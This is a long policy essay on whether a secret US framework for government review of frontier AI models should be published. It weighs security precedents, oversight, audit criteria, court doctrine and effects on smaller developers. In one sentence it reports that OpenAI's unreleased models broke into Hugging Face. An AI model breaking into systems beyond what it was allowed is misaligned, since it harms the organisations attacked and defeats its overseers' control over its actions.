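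The number of attackers is one detail worth hiding. If public guidance required guards to prepare for eight attackers (an invented figure), a terrorist group would know to bring twelve. The public phrase "one or more teams" is much less useful. The NRC also stages mock attacks on plants and publishes yearly totals of the results, but it doesn't explain how the mock attackers got past a particular plant's guards.

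Outsiders could still find something to criticise in the public text. Advocacy groups objected that the rule did not require guards to defend plants against aircraft, and they took the NRC to court. The NRC argued that the military and aviation security agencies were better placed to prevent such attacks, and the court upheld the rule in 2009. Terrorists could read about the gap too, but the NRC accepted that risk even though an attack could be catastrophic. The case therefore partly answers the fear that a public list exposes whatever it leaves out.

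The US security programme for chemical plants, which ran from 2007 until Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023, was partly public and partly secret. The Department of Homeland Security published a list of more than 300 chemicals and the amount of each that required a site to report to the department. A site with 2,500 pounds of chlorine that could leak into the air, for example, had to report. The department kept secret the method it used to sort the most dangerous sites into four risk tiers, as well as the sites' security weaknesses.

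The NRC can brief nuclear plants privately because it licenses every one in the country. Homeland Security had to publish its list of dangerous chemicals and quantities because it could not know in advance which farms, factories and swimming-pool suppliers stored them, and sites needed to see the quantities to comply. It eventually collected information from about 40,000 sites. Terrorists learned little from the list, because the dangers of chemicals such as chlorine were already in chemistry textbooks.

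But in 2013, GAO found that the confidential ranking did not properly account for differences in threat and vulnerability between sites, and recommended an outside expert review. Chemists and plant managers might have noticed these flaws years earlier if they could have read the general method. Officials could have published that method without revealing any site's tier.

### How the pipeline rules became public

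In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the American East Coast. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also protects pipelines, responded with two emergency directives. The first made operators report cyber incidents, appoint a security coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. The second, in July, required them to adopt specified protections, write a plan for keeping fuel moving during an attack and have an outsider review the design of their systems every year.

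TSA restricted the second directive as "sensitive security information", a legal category for unclassified material that could endanger transport if published. Security directives fall into this category automatically unless the head of TSA decides that releasing one would serve public safety or transport security. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022), he made that decision for two railway directives in December 2021, but the pipeline directive stayed restricted when TSA amended it later that month.

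The railway directives contained only general duties, such as reporting incidents and preparing a response plan, while the pipeline directive set specific measures, including deadlines for installing security updates. An attacker who knew that every operator had, say, 30 days to install an update would know how long a newly discovered flaw was likely to remain open.

Dragos, which sells industrial security products, explains in *How to Implement the Revised TSA Pipeline Security Directive* that operators considered the pipeline directive too prescriptive and that much of the equipment controlling pipelines could not easily meet it. TSA consulted the industry and, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022), studied what operators had submitted under the old version.

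The new version came out on 21 July 2022, and TSA put it online. The Congressional Research Service (2022) summarises it as a set of security outcomes that operators must achieve. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) lists four:

- separating office computers from the systems that run the pipeline, so that the pipeline can operate safely if hackers get into the office;
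- keeping unauthorised people out of critical systems;
- monitoring those systems continuously for threats;
- installing security updates promptly, starting with the greatest risks.

Each operator must explain in a plan how it will achieve these outcomes, and TSA must approve the plan. The plans remain protected from public disclosure. The public therefore knows that an operator must separate its two networks, but not which equipment it uses or where the connection is weakest.

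The official reason for the rewrite was flexibility, and TSA (2022) described the new measures as "performance-based – rather than prescriptive". In its notice, Homeland Security mentions that the directive is online but gives no reason for lifting the restriction. The restriction was most likely lifted because the rewrite moved the sensitive details into the operators' plans, leaving little in the directive for an attacker to use. TSA has also published later versions, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for public comment.

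Secrecy may have been reasonable in the weeks after the Colonial attack, when officials wanted specific protections in place fast. Within about a year, they had a version of the rules they were willing to publish. They could probably have published the general duties in the July 2021 directive from the start, since they published similar duties for railways that December.

### Publishing a limit that a rival can read

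Export controls are a harder test of openness, because foreign governments are among the most interested readers. The Commerce Department's 2023 rule on advanced chips used a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). The rule controlled chips scoring 4,800 or more, so exporting an A100 to China required a licence.

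An earlier version of the rule, from October 2022, also considered how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power but a slower connection, so it was legal to sell in China. Officials restricted such chips too a year later, but publication had helped Chinese companies get useful chips in the meantime. However, exporters and customs officers could not have applied a secret limit, and Nvidia would have learned it anyway once officials had approved or refused a few licences.

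Officials keep other parts of the system private, including companies' licence applications. De Mooy's proposed public screen for AI models follows the same pattern. In January 2025, the Commerce Department also set a public threshold for AI models when it announced controls on exporting the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Rivals could learn very little about American cyber defences from such a threshold.

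### How banks let hackers test them

Financial regulators publish the methods they use to test banks' defences with simulated attacks. The Bank of England started its programme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by authorities to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years.

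The procedures differ in detail but follow the same basic steps:

1. The bank and its regulator agree which services matter most, such as payments, and which systems support them.
2. Specialists research who might attack this bank and how they would probably do it.
3. Hired hackers use that research to attack the bank's live systems. Under the detailed EU rules, this stage lasts at least 12 weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about it, so its security staff respond as they would to a real attack.
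4. The testers and the security staff go through what happened. The bank then writes a plan to repair the weaknesses and reports to its regulator.

Anyone can read the guides to these steps, including who must approve what. The timing, attack plan and results of each test stay private. The Bank of England also publishes anonymised summaries of common weaknesses, which often include poor control of passwords and access. Criminals already look for weak passwords, so the summaries help them little, but untested banks can use them to check for the same problems. In the EU, a bank that completes a test gets an official attestation that regulators in other member states can rely on instead of repeating the test.

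These programmes are probably the closest precedent for the AI review because they also measure hacking under realistic conditions. They are good evidence that regulators can publish who runs a test, how long it lasts and what happens afterwards without revealing the attack.

A bank test reveals a weakness in one bank, which that bank can repair, whereas an AI test may reveal that a model can break into thousands of organisations that took no part in the test. Keeping the finding secret protects these organisations from attackers who have not thought of the method, but it also leaves them unprepared for a rival model that can do the same thing.

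### Which AI material is sensitive?

The table compares different kinds of AI material with these older rules, considering security alone.

| AI material | Closest precedent | Security case for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and scoring details | Attack plans in bank tests | Strong while the tests are in use |
| Software flaws that a model finds | Weaknesses in a bank's live systems | Strong until users have had time to install a repair |
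| Gaps in the government's tests or defences | Pipeline operators' security plans | Strong until officials close the gaps |
| Names of trusted partners | Risk tiers of chemical plants | Moderate for vulnerable organisations, weak for the selection criteria |
| Rules for protecting unreleased models on government computers | The 2022 pipeline directive | Weak for general requirements, strong for passwords and network layouts |
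| Thresholds and broad capability categories | Nuclear rule, chemical quantities, chip limits | Usually weak |
| Decision-makers, review deadlines and appeals | Guides to bank tests | Very weak |

Secrecy about a software flaw needs a time limit because it helps defenders only while someone is working on a repair. Intelligence agencies may want to keep the flaw secret for longer so that they can use it themselves. In November 2017, the White House published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, including which agencies take part and what they must consider, but its decisions about individual flaws remain classified. The NSA runs the secretariat for that process, so there is a precedent for publishing the procedure behind some of the agency's most sensitive decisions.

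A deadline for installing security updates, like those in the first pipeline rules, can show attackers when a system is vulnerable, but a deadline for officials to finish reviewing a model does not. A thief might find it useful to know that an unreleased model will be on government computers for up to 30 days, but the executive order already made that public.

Officials' names may also need some protection, because foreign spies could target junior staff who handle unreleased models. Publishing the name of the responsible office is enough to tell developers who decides.

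Keeping harmless parts of the rules secret can weaken security. According to Semafor, industry figures worried that companies the White House had not briefed would decline to join the review because they knew too little about it. A small developer might then release a dangerous model that officials had never seen. Because participation is voluntary, officials have a reason to publish at least the terms companies would be agreeing to.

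### When the name of a capability is a clue

Comparisons with older rules are weakest where naming a danger would itself reveal useful information. Everyone knows about truck bombs, so the NRC reveals almost nothing by mentioning them. But an AI model might have an ability that only the government and one company know is possible. Listing that ability as a category in published rules would show rivals that it is achievable, which is often the most valuable thing a researcher can learn.

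Whether a category is safe to publish depends largely on how detailed it is. A public rule could safely include "finding and exploiting software flaws", which the executive order, published tests and several companies' safety frameworks already discuss. "Taking control of a particular brand of water pump through its update system" would be close to an instruction, so it belongs in the protected guidance.

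Changes to a public list can also reveal information. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had built the atomic bomb. The first version mentioned that a waste product had nearly stopped some American reactors from working. The publisher's edition a few weeks later left this out, but Soviet readers noticed the deletion, which drew attention to the problem officials wanted to hide.

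An AI regulator that added "attacks on satellites" to its published list of dangers two days after receiving a new model would reveal much of what it had found. It could reduce this risk by using broad categories and updating them on fixed dates. It could also list dangers that no current model poses, so that a danger's inclusion would not mean a model already posed it.

These precautions won't work for every discovery. If a model revealed an unexpected way to attack hospitals or power grids, publishing even a vague category might prompt rivals to look for it. Officials would then have good reason to withhold the category, at least until defenders had prepared or someone else had published the idea.

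## Can legislators, auditors and courts check a rule the public cannot read?

Legislators, auditors and judges can check whether officials follow a rule that the public can't read, if officials let them see it. They have been much worse at noticing when a secret rule is unlawful or doesn't work. The best-documented American example is a surveillance programme that ran for seven years before the public learned of it.

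### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain court orders for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Anyone could read the statute. But beginning in 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted the government's argument that the section allowed bulk collection of phone records, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

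The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, and they covered millions of people with no known link to terrorism. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts couldn't know in advance which calls would matter. Few people who read section 215 would have guessed that it meant this, so critics called the interpretation secret law.

Closed oversight did catch some problems. The court let the NSA search the records only for phone numbers that the agency had good reason to connect with terrorism. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had broken this condition. Every day, it had compared new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the condition. For about six months afterwards, the NSA needed the court's approval for almost every search.

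Two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, also had some success. By their account, they spent much of 2011 privately pressing officials for evidence that a separate programme, which collected email records, was useful. Officials couldn't provide any, and shut the programme down that year.

But closed oversight did not settle whether the phone programme was legal. The court did not write a full opinion on its legality until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of its orders. Congress twice extended section 215 while the programme was running. Officials had prepared a classified explanation for members to read before they voted, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, an original architect of the Patriot Act, complained that officials had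 briefed only some members, according to Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013).

Members who did know could not explain the problem to anyone else. Wyden and Udall wrote to the attorney general that most Americans "would be stunned" to learn how the court had interpreted the law, according to *Secret Law*, an archived account of their letters. They also admitted that they had at first believed officials' claims about the programme's importance and only later became sceptical. If two of the programme's most persistent critics initially accepted those claims, less attentive members probably asked even fewer questions.

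The PCLOB examined the programme after the leak, and in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) a three-to-two majority concluded that section 215 did not authorise it. The board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme exceeded the statute. Congress ended bulk collection the next month, two years after the leak revealed an interpretation that had been secret for seven years.

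Some lawyers denied that this was secret law, and *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?* (Donesa, 2014) questioned the label. Defenders of the programme argued that Congress had accepted the interpretation by renewing the statute. The board disagreed, reasoning that renewing a law can't save an interpretation that contradicts its plain meaning (reprinted on the blog barnoldlaw, 2014). The board was split on legality, so reasonable lawyers who had seen everything could still differ, but they could have had that argument in 2006.

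Phone customers could not complain because they did not know the government had their records. Leading AI developers, by contrast, know when the government reviews their models and can take their concerns to Congress unless a nondisclosure term prevents it.

### What Congress can find out about the AI review

To check the AI review, a legislator would need at least the text of the framework, the legal authority for it, and figures on how many models officials had reviewed, delayed or restricted. The executive order guarantees none of this. Hickok points out that it does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. It also gives no role to the GAO, Congress's auditor.

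The intelligence committees are the obvious place for a closed briefing because they oversee the NSA, but the review also involves the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House's cyber office, which answer mainly to other committees. Unless the committees work together, each may see only part of the review.

On 3 August, five senators, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration about its policy on restricting models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". Officials may have briefed Warner privately since then, but in August even he had to ask by letter. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic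 senators asked in October about industry's influence on the framework.

Congress also had to decide whether to renew the liability protections that GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, appears to depend on. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Senate voted in August to extend them to 11 December, while the House passed a bill without an extension. It also says that legislators had not seen GOLD EAGLE's terms. If that's right, they were in much the same position as members who renewed section 215 without knowing how the government was using it.

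The GAO could help because it has professional auditors and a legal right to most agencies' records. It can sue an agency that refuses to hand them over, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Since the NSA's director decides which models qualify, officials could try to use that exception. The GAO also depends on Congress's interest. In 2008, its head told a Senate hearing that it still had office space at the NSA but did not use it, because nobody in Congress was asking it to do work there.

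Legislators have proposed several AI bills in 2026, but most would require more disclosure from companies than from the government. The Frontier Act would require developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and undergo outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new Commerce Department official would license the reviewers (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to giving Congress regular information from the government. It would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees when the department receives a report of a serious incident,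 according to De Mooy. But none of these proposals, as described so far, would make the White House publish its framework.

Congress may get more answers in 2027 because Democrats won both chambers in November and will chair the committees and control most subpoenas from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming chairs have promised many investigations of AI companies and the administration, and that one of the Frontier Act's sponsors is rewriting it to expand incident reporting. A committee could obtain the framework by subpoena without making it public, and would then have to decide how much to disclose.

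Closed briefings in Washington don't help state legislators. Becker (2026), a California state senator, says in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, written in support of Protect Democracy's lawsuit, that no member of his legislature may read the federal framework. California was considering a bill to designate independent organisations that would check AI models. Legislators wanted to know whether the bill's standards would match, complement or conflict with the federal ones. They also worried that federal officials might claim that the framework overrode the state's law, even though the law's drafters had never seen it.

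### Why an audit needs a standard its readers can see

An audit compares facts with benchmarks, which auditors call criteria. A financial auditor, for example, compares a company's accounts with published accounting rules. For audits of other subjects, such as computer security, many accountants follow the international standard ISAE 3000 or similar rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

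Both sets of rules require the criteria to be suitable and available to the people who will use the auditor's report. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Under the AICPA's rules, an auditor may use criteria that only certain parties can see, but must then restrict the report to those parties. An auditor following these rules therefore could not properly tell the public that a model had passed a standard the public was not allowed to read.

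Suppose an auditor asks a model for help with 1,000 attacks on computer networks, and it refuses 970 times. If a public standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of such requests, even when users reword them, a reader can see that the model passed by two percentage points. The reader can also see that it helped 30 times, and can argue that 95% is too low for a model with millions of users.

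If the standard is secret, the auditor might report only that the model "met the applicable requirements". The required refusal rate could be 95% or 50%, and the test might not have included reworded requests. Even if the auditor published the figure of 970 refusals, readers would not know what kind of requests the model had refused. They could reasonably conclude that an auditor was satisfied, but not that the model was safe. They also couldn't compare it with a competitor's model that had passed a different secret standard.

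An audit can be inadequate even when its criteria are public. KPMG approved the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent two weeks before the bank failed. But because the accounting rules were public, readers could work out how the bank had passed its audit despite its large bond losses.

The external auditors promised under the White House Accord will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under the Accord, the signers will also "meet regularly to establish standards". If the signers write the audit criteria themselves and keep them private, the public will learn very little from the audits. Publishing the criteria would at least let outsiders judge whether they are too weak. Crowell & Moring also warn that competitors who meet to set standards may face antitrust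 claims, which is another reason to let outsiders see what they agree on.

Illinois' SB 315 is a better starting point because it combines outside audits with frameworks that companies must publish. An auditor can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework. A developer with a vague framework would pass the audit easily, but readers could see how little it had promised.

Auditors of computer services already combine public criteria with private reports. In SOC 2, a common type of security audit, the AICPA publishes the criteria, but the company shows the detailed report only to customers and others who need it. A company that wants to advertise the result can get a shorter public version. AI auditors could use the same approach to keep descriptions of a model's weaknesses from attackers. California's SB 813, the bill that Becker described, would require the organisations that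 check models to tell the state which standards and methods they use.

### What courts say about secret law

The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal advice, but the US Supreme Court has ruled that they can't use this exemption to hide the rules they actually use to decide cases, which lawyers call an agency's working law. In the leading case, *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), Sears had asked for memos from the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, who decides whether to bring complaints about unfair treatment of workers.

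The court ordered the release of memos explaining decisions not to bring a complaint, because those decisions were final. It did not require the release of memos explaining decisions to bring one, because they contained lawyers' preparation for ongoing cases.

If officials are using the White House framework to decide which models to review, it looks much more like working law than advice. *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013) is an encouraging precedent for people who want to read the framework. The government had claimed the privilege for communications with the president to withhold an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, which officials had distributed widely within the government. A federal judge in Washington ordered the directive's release and criticised the idea that a president could govern by "secret law".

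However, the working law doctrine still lets an agency withhold advice that it hasn't adopted as its own policy. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold a legal opinion on how the FBI could obtain phone records, because the office that wrote it had no power to set the FBI's policy. A request for the legal analysis behind the AI framework could fail for the same reason.

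Such requests can also take years. In 2022, a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked for the Justice Department's analysis of whether a government digital currency would need new legislation. The department refused in 2025, citing privileges that protect deliberations and legal advice. A court has since dismissed his lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026).

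The doctrine also does not override the separate exemptions for classified material and for information that another statute protects. The White House's cyber office has claimed both for the AI framework, as Bot Mutiny reported. A judge can read the document privately and decide whether officials classified it properly, but judges usually defer to them on national security. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part in the decision and considers each document separately. If officials classified the framework only after Protect Democracy asked for it in August, the court may want to know whether they followed that procedure.

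Judges can also decide a challenge to a secret rule without letting the challenger read it. In July 2002, John Gilmore, a technology entrepreneur, tried to board domestic flights without showing identification. Airline staff refused, and he sued. The government at first would not confirm that a written rule existed, and it withheld the text from him because the rule was sensitive security information.

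In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), a federal appeals court read a secret rule on airline passenger identification in private and upheld it. The judges held that the rule let passengers choose between showing identification and accepting a more thorough search, and that Gilmore had enough notice because airline staff had told him what he had to do. The case shows that a court can check a secret rule for some legal faults. But Gilmore's lawyers had never seen the text, so they could not point out an ambiguous phrase or a conflict with another rule, and the judges had to look for such problems without their help.

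### Why a voluntary scheme is harder to challenge

Gilmore could show that someone had stopped him from boarding a plane, but a company that joins a voluntary AI review would first have to explain why it could not have refused. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts usually review only an agency's final action, which means a completed decision with legal consequences. An informal phone call suggesting that a company delay its launch probably doesn't qualify. The president is not an agency under the Act, so the executive order itself is also difficult to challenge under it.

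A developer could wait for the government to take formal action against it before going to court, but that might not help much. The statute behind the export controls that shut down Anthropic's models in June exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. The company could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution.

Anthropic successfully challenged a formal decision, the Department of War's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. The company had a named decision to challenge and public statements from officials to use as evidence. The ruling may not last, because the government can appeal and another court has a related case.

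Courts can also examine whether a request that officials call voluntary was in fact coercive. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that New York's financial regulator had violated the First Amendment if, as alleged, she had privately pressed insurers to stop working with gun groups. But courts can step in only if someone learns of the pressure and sues, and an AI company that expects to submit its next model to the same officials has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

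Customers and researchers must first show that the government's action harmed them. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Four months later, the leaked section 215 order named a Verizon company. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of that company, so it could sue, and it won the 2015 appeal. A hospital that loses early access to an AI model might need to know who removed it from the list, and why, before a judge would hear its case.

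### Does publication build trust or improve rules?

ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organisations, told President Trump in September that a confidential framework could erode public trust. The signers came from across the political spectrum and included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages for security reasons. The coalition's breadth suggests that distrust of the secrecy isn't limited to Trump's opponents, but it is weak evidence that publishing the framework would make people trust it.

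Experiments on trust have had mixed results. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, where giving people more information about government had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) tested how people judged imaginary decisions about schools. Openness could make a decision more acceptable, but careful reasons given after a closed meeting often worked about as well.

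These experiments involved ordinary government decisions, so they may not predict how people would react to a secret review of AI. Trust is also a poor measure of success. The papers on Silicon Valley Bank probably made readers trust bank supervisors less, and for good reason. If the White House framework were badly designed, publishing it should reduce trust in it.

There is better evidence that publishing a draft leads officials to change it. GAO's *Agencies Could Take Additional Steps to Respond to Public Comments* (2012) examined major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. It found that agencies often improved the rules when they invited comments afterwards and responded to them. In many other cases, agencies asked for comments but never responded.

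But officials don't listen equally to everyone. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. It found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted, but it found no similar response to other groups. The businesses may have sent more useful technical information or had more influence. Either way, a public comment period doesn't guarantee that officials will act on a safety researcher's warning.

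Even so, secrecy seems unlikely to correct this bias. AI companies have already commented on a draft of the White House framework, so keeping it private excludes the groups that officials were already least likely to hear. According to Becker, California amended SB 813 after consumer advocates objected to a provision on companies' liability. Whether that improved the bill depends on one's view of liability, but the advocates could object only because they had read it.

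### Cleared inspectors, summaries and delayed publication

Supporters of confidentiality can reply that a government can be accountable without publishing everything. It can give independent experts security clearance, publish a summary, or release the full text once it is no longer sensitive. The experiments on school decisions support this view, because explaining a closed decision afterwards often satisfied people.

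The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes one such arrangement, in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't rely on money from AI developers. The paper objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It also proposes that a civilian agency publish the criteria for trusted partners.

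This would probably catch more errors than the present arrangement, particularly in the classified tests. But many of these centres depend on funding from the Department of War, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the officials whose work they were checking.

The PCLOB also shows the risk of relying on a cleared watchdog. Its 2014 report was unusually influential, but its recommendations were only advice. All five members agreed on ten of the twelve, according to the chairman's testimony. A year after the report, the government had still not ended the phone programme, which was the board's first recommendation (Common Dreams, 2015).

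On another occasion, the administration withheld one of the board's reports while citing the board's earlier public reports as proof of effective oversight, according to *Wyden Criticizes Trump Administration for Covering Up Surveillance Report*, from Senator Wyden's office. The board also had too few members to function at the time. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members, again leaving it unable to make formal decisions. An oversight board provides little protection if officials can withhold its reports or leave its seats empty when they most want to avoid scrutiny.

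Summaries can work if the law specifies when officials must publish them and what they must include. After the section 215 scandal, Congress required officials to review the surveillance court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as practicable. If they could not release even a redacted opinion, they generally had to publish an unclassified summary. Lawyers can now at least learn that the court has adopted an important new interpretation, though they may still be unable to judge whether the full reasoning is sound.

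Delayed publication helps people find out what went wrong, but it can't affect a decision officials have already made. When Becker wrote his declaration, for example, California's legislature was about to end its session, and legislators could not use records released later to decide how to vote.

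## Who gains when only some companies know the rules?

Companies that have seen an unpublished framework can plan for a review, while their competitors have to guess. A developer commits to a training schedule, a testing team and a launch date months before its model is finished. If it knows what officials want to examine and how long they may take, it can fit the review into that schedule. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't tell whether its model is covered or what joining would require.

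### One model, two launch dates

Imagine a company called Alder that has 40 employees and spends $3 million a month. It is training a closed model that finds and repairs software flaws, and it has promised customers a launch on 1 June. For simplicity, assume the model goes straight from the review to the public.

Suppose officials have told Alder that they want a nearly finished model and may keep it for up to 30 days. Alder also knows that a company's own employees have limited access to the model during the review, a condition Axios reported. It therefore finishes the model by 2 May and spends the rest of the month on contracts and manuals, which don't require access to the model. The review ends by 1 June, and Alder launches on time.

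Without a briefing, Alder plans to keep improving the model until late May. On 25 May, it asks officials whether the model qualifies, as the executive order allows. If they take two weeks to say yes and then use all 30 days, Alder launches on 8 July, 37 days late, after spending about $3.7 million it hadn't planned for. If they take two weeks to say no, it still launches a week late.

Alder could skip the review, but a company with one product might not survive a shutdown like Anthropic's in June. Alder could also avoid the review by letting anyone download the model, because the framework reportedly exempts open models, but then nobody could recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous. Publishing the framework would not remove the incentive to avoid review this way, though it would let outsiders warn officials about it.

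Leaks have narrowed the gap. Alder's managers could have learned most of these conditions from the press, although they would be risking the company on anonymous accounts. Axios reported that officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so even the briefed companies rely largely on memory. Their main advantages are probably that they know whom to call and that some of them helped to edit the text.

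### Inside and outside the room

Several smaller companies joined the leading developers at the August briefing, but nobody has published their names or explained how officials chose them. They seem to have been exceptions, because Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations.

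The exemption for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spares their developers a possible delay. But Fortune reported that some of these developers feared losing customers to closed models that seemed "government-approved", and that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

The exemption may not last. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials at the briefing told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. A developer that starts training an open-weight model now can't be sure the exemption will still exist when it finishes.

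Smaller companies also have less reason to join. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". A large developer with federal contracts and frequent business in Washington has a lot to gain from the government's goodwill. A start-up may see only a month's delay and the expense of meeting security terms it has not read. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials were expected to base the framework on evaluations already under way. If they did, companies whose models the government had already tested would have known roughly what to expect even without a briefing.

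There is no public data on whether companies that were not briefed have stayed out of the review, as some in the industry feared. Semafor reported that officials planned a public event to promote the framework, which would have been an easy opportunity to tell other developers how to join.

### Licensing, capture and moats

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what President Biden had done. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report safety test results for models above a published computing threshold. Trump's review imposes no formal duty, so on paper it is less burdensome. Thierer has a stronger case that it is arbitrary. Developers could calculate whether Biden's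 order applied to them, but they can't do so for Trump's review because it depends on a term that officials have not defined.

The coalition that wrote to Trump in September warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, entrench their models and "enable regulatory capture". Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. The coalition's letter, which ARI published, offers no evidence that this has happened. Alder's late launch would show that secrecy can hurt a competitor even if every official is impartial, but to prove capture, someone would have to show that companies changed the rules in their own favour.

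What is known about the framework does not fit a simple story of capture by the leading firms, because the largest companies want different things and at least one of them did not get its way. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* described the exemption for open models as a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued that open models were good for AI's development and security. Axios reported that he met Trump and the commerce secretary in the week before the briefing, though the timing does not prove that he persuaded them.

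A more suspicious detail is that, according to Axios, the final framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models, even though OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face weeks before. Companies might have removed such a process from the draft, or officials might never have included one. Anyone with both versions could check in a few minutes.

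Published rules can protect established companies too. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned about companies that use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat". If a rule required every developer to spend $5 million on testing, the cost would barely affect OpenAI but would take almost two months of Alder's budget. Publishing the rule would at least let Alder object to the cost or propose a cheaper test.

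### Customers, allies and trusted partners

A customer may choose a competitor that has been briefed on the rules over Alder, even if Alder's model is better. Suppose a hospital group wants an AI system to check its network for weaknesses and must replace its old one by August. It asks both companies whether a government review could delay delivery. The competitor can describe the procedure and offer a date, while Alder can only say that it doesn't know. A cautious buyer would treat that uncertainty as a risk, though no public sales figures show how often this happens.

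Allied governments have a similar problem on a larger scale. A bank in Frankfurt may run the same software as a bank in New York. If only the American bank gets a new model early, it can repair the flaws the model finds while the German bank waits for the public launch. Axios reported that allies outside the process had to guess how the review would work. They can't plan their own emergency repairs around it or tell their banks whether to expect early access.

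Early access is also commercially valuable. Suppose two firms sell cybersecurity services, and officials let one of them use a new model 30 days before launch. That firm uses the model to find 40 serious flaws in its clients' systems, and it can fix them and advertise the result before its competitor has tried the model. The competitor doesn't know whether officials rejected it for weak security, considered it too small or had never heard of it, so it doesn't know how to improve its chances next time.

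The developer also gains, because the executive order lets it help choose the partners. A salesperson could hint that a larger contract would improve a customer's chances of early access. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, but the withheld government messages apparently draw on developers' customer lists, so the temptation is real. Published criteria would make this riskier. If the rules favoured organisations that protect many people and can keep a model secure, a rejected water company could ask why a less important customer of the developer had received access.

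### What private meetings were worth at the Federal Reserve

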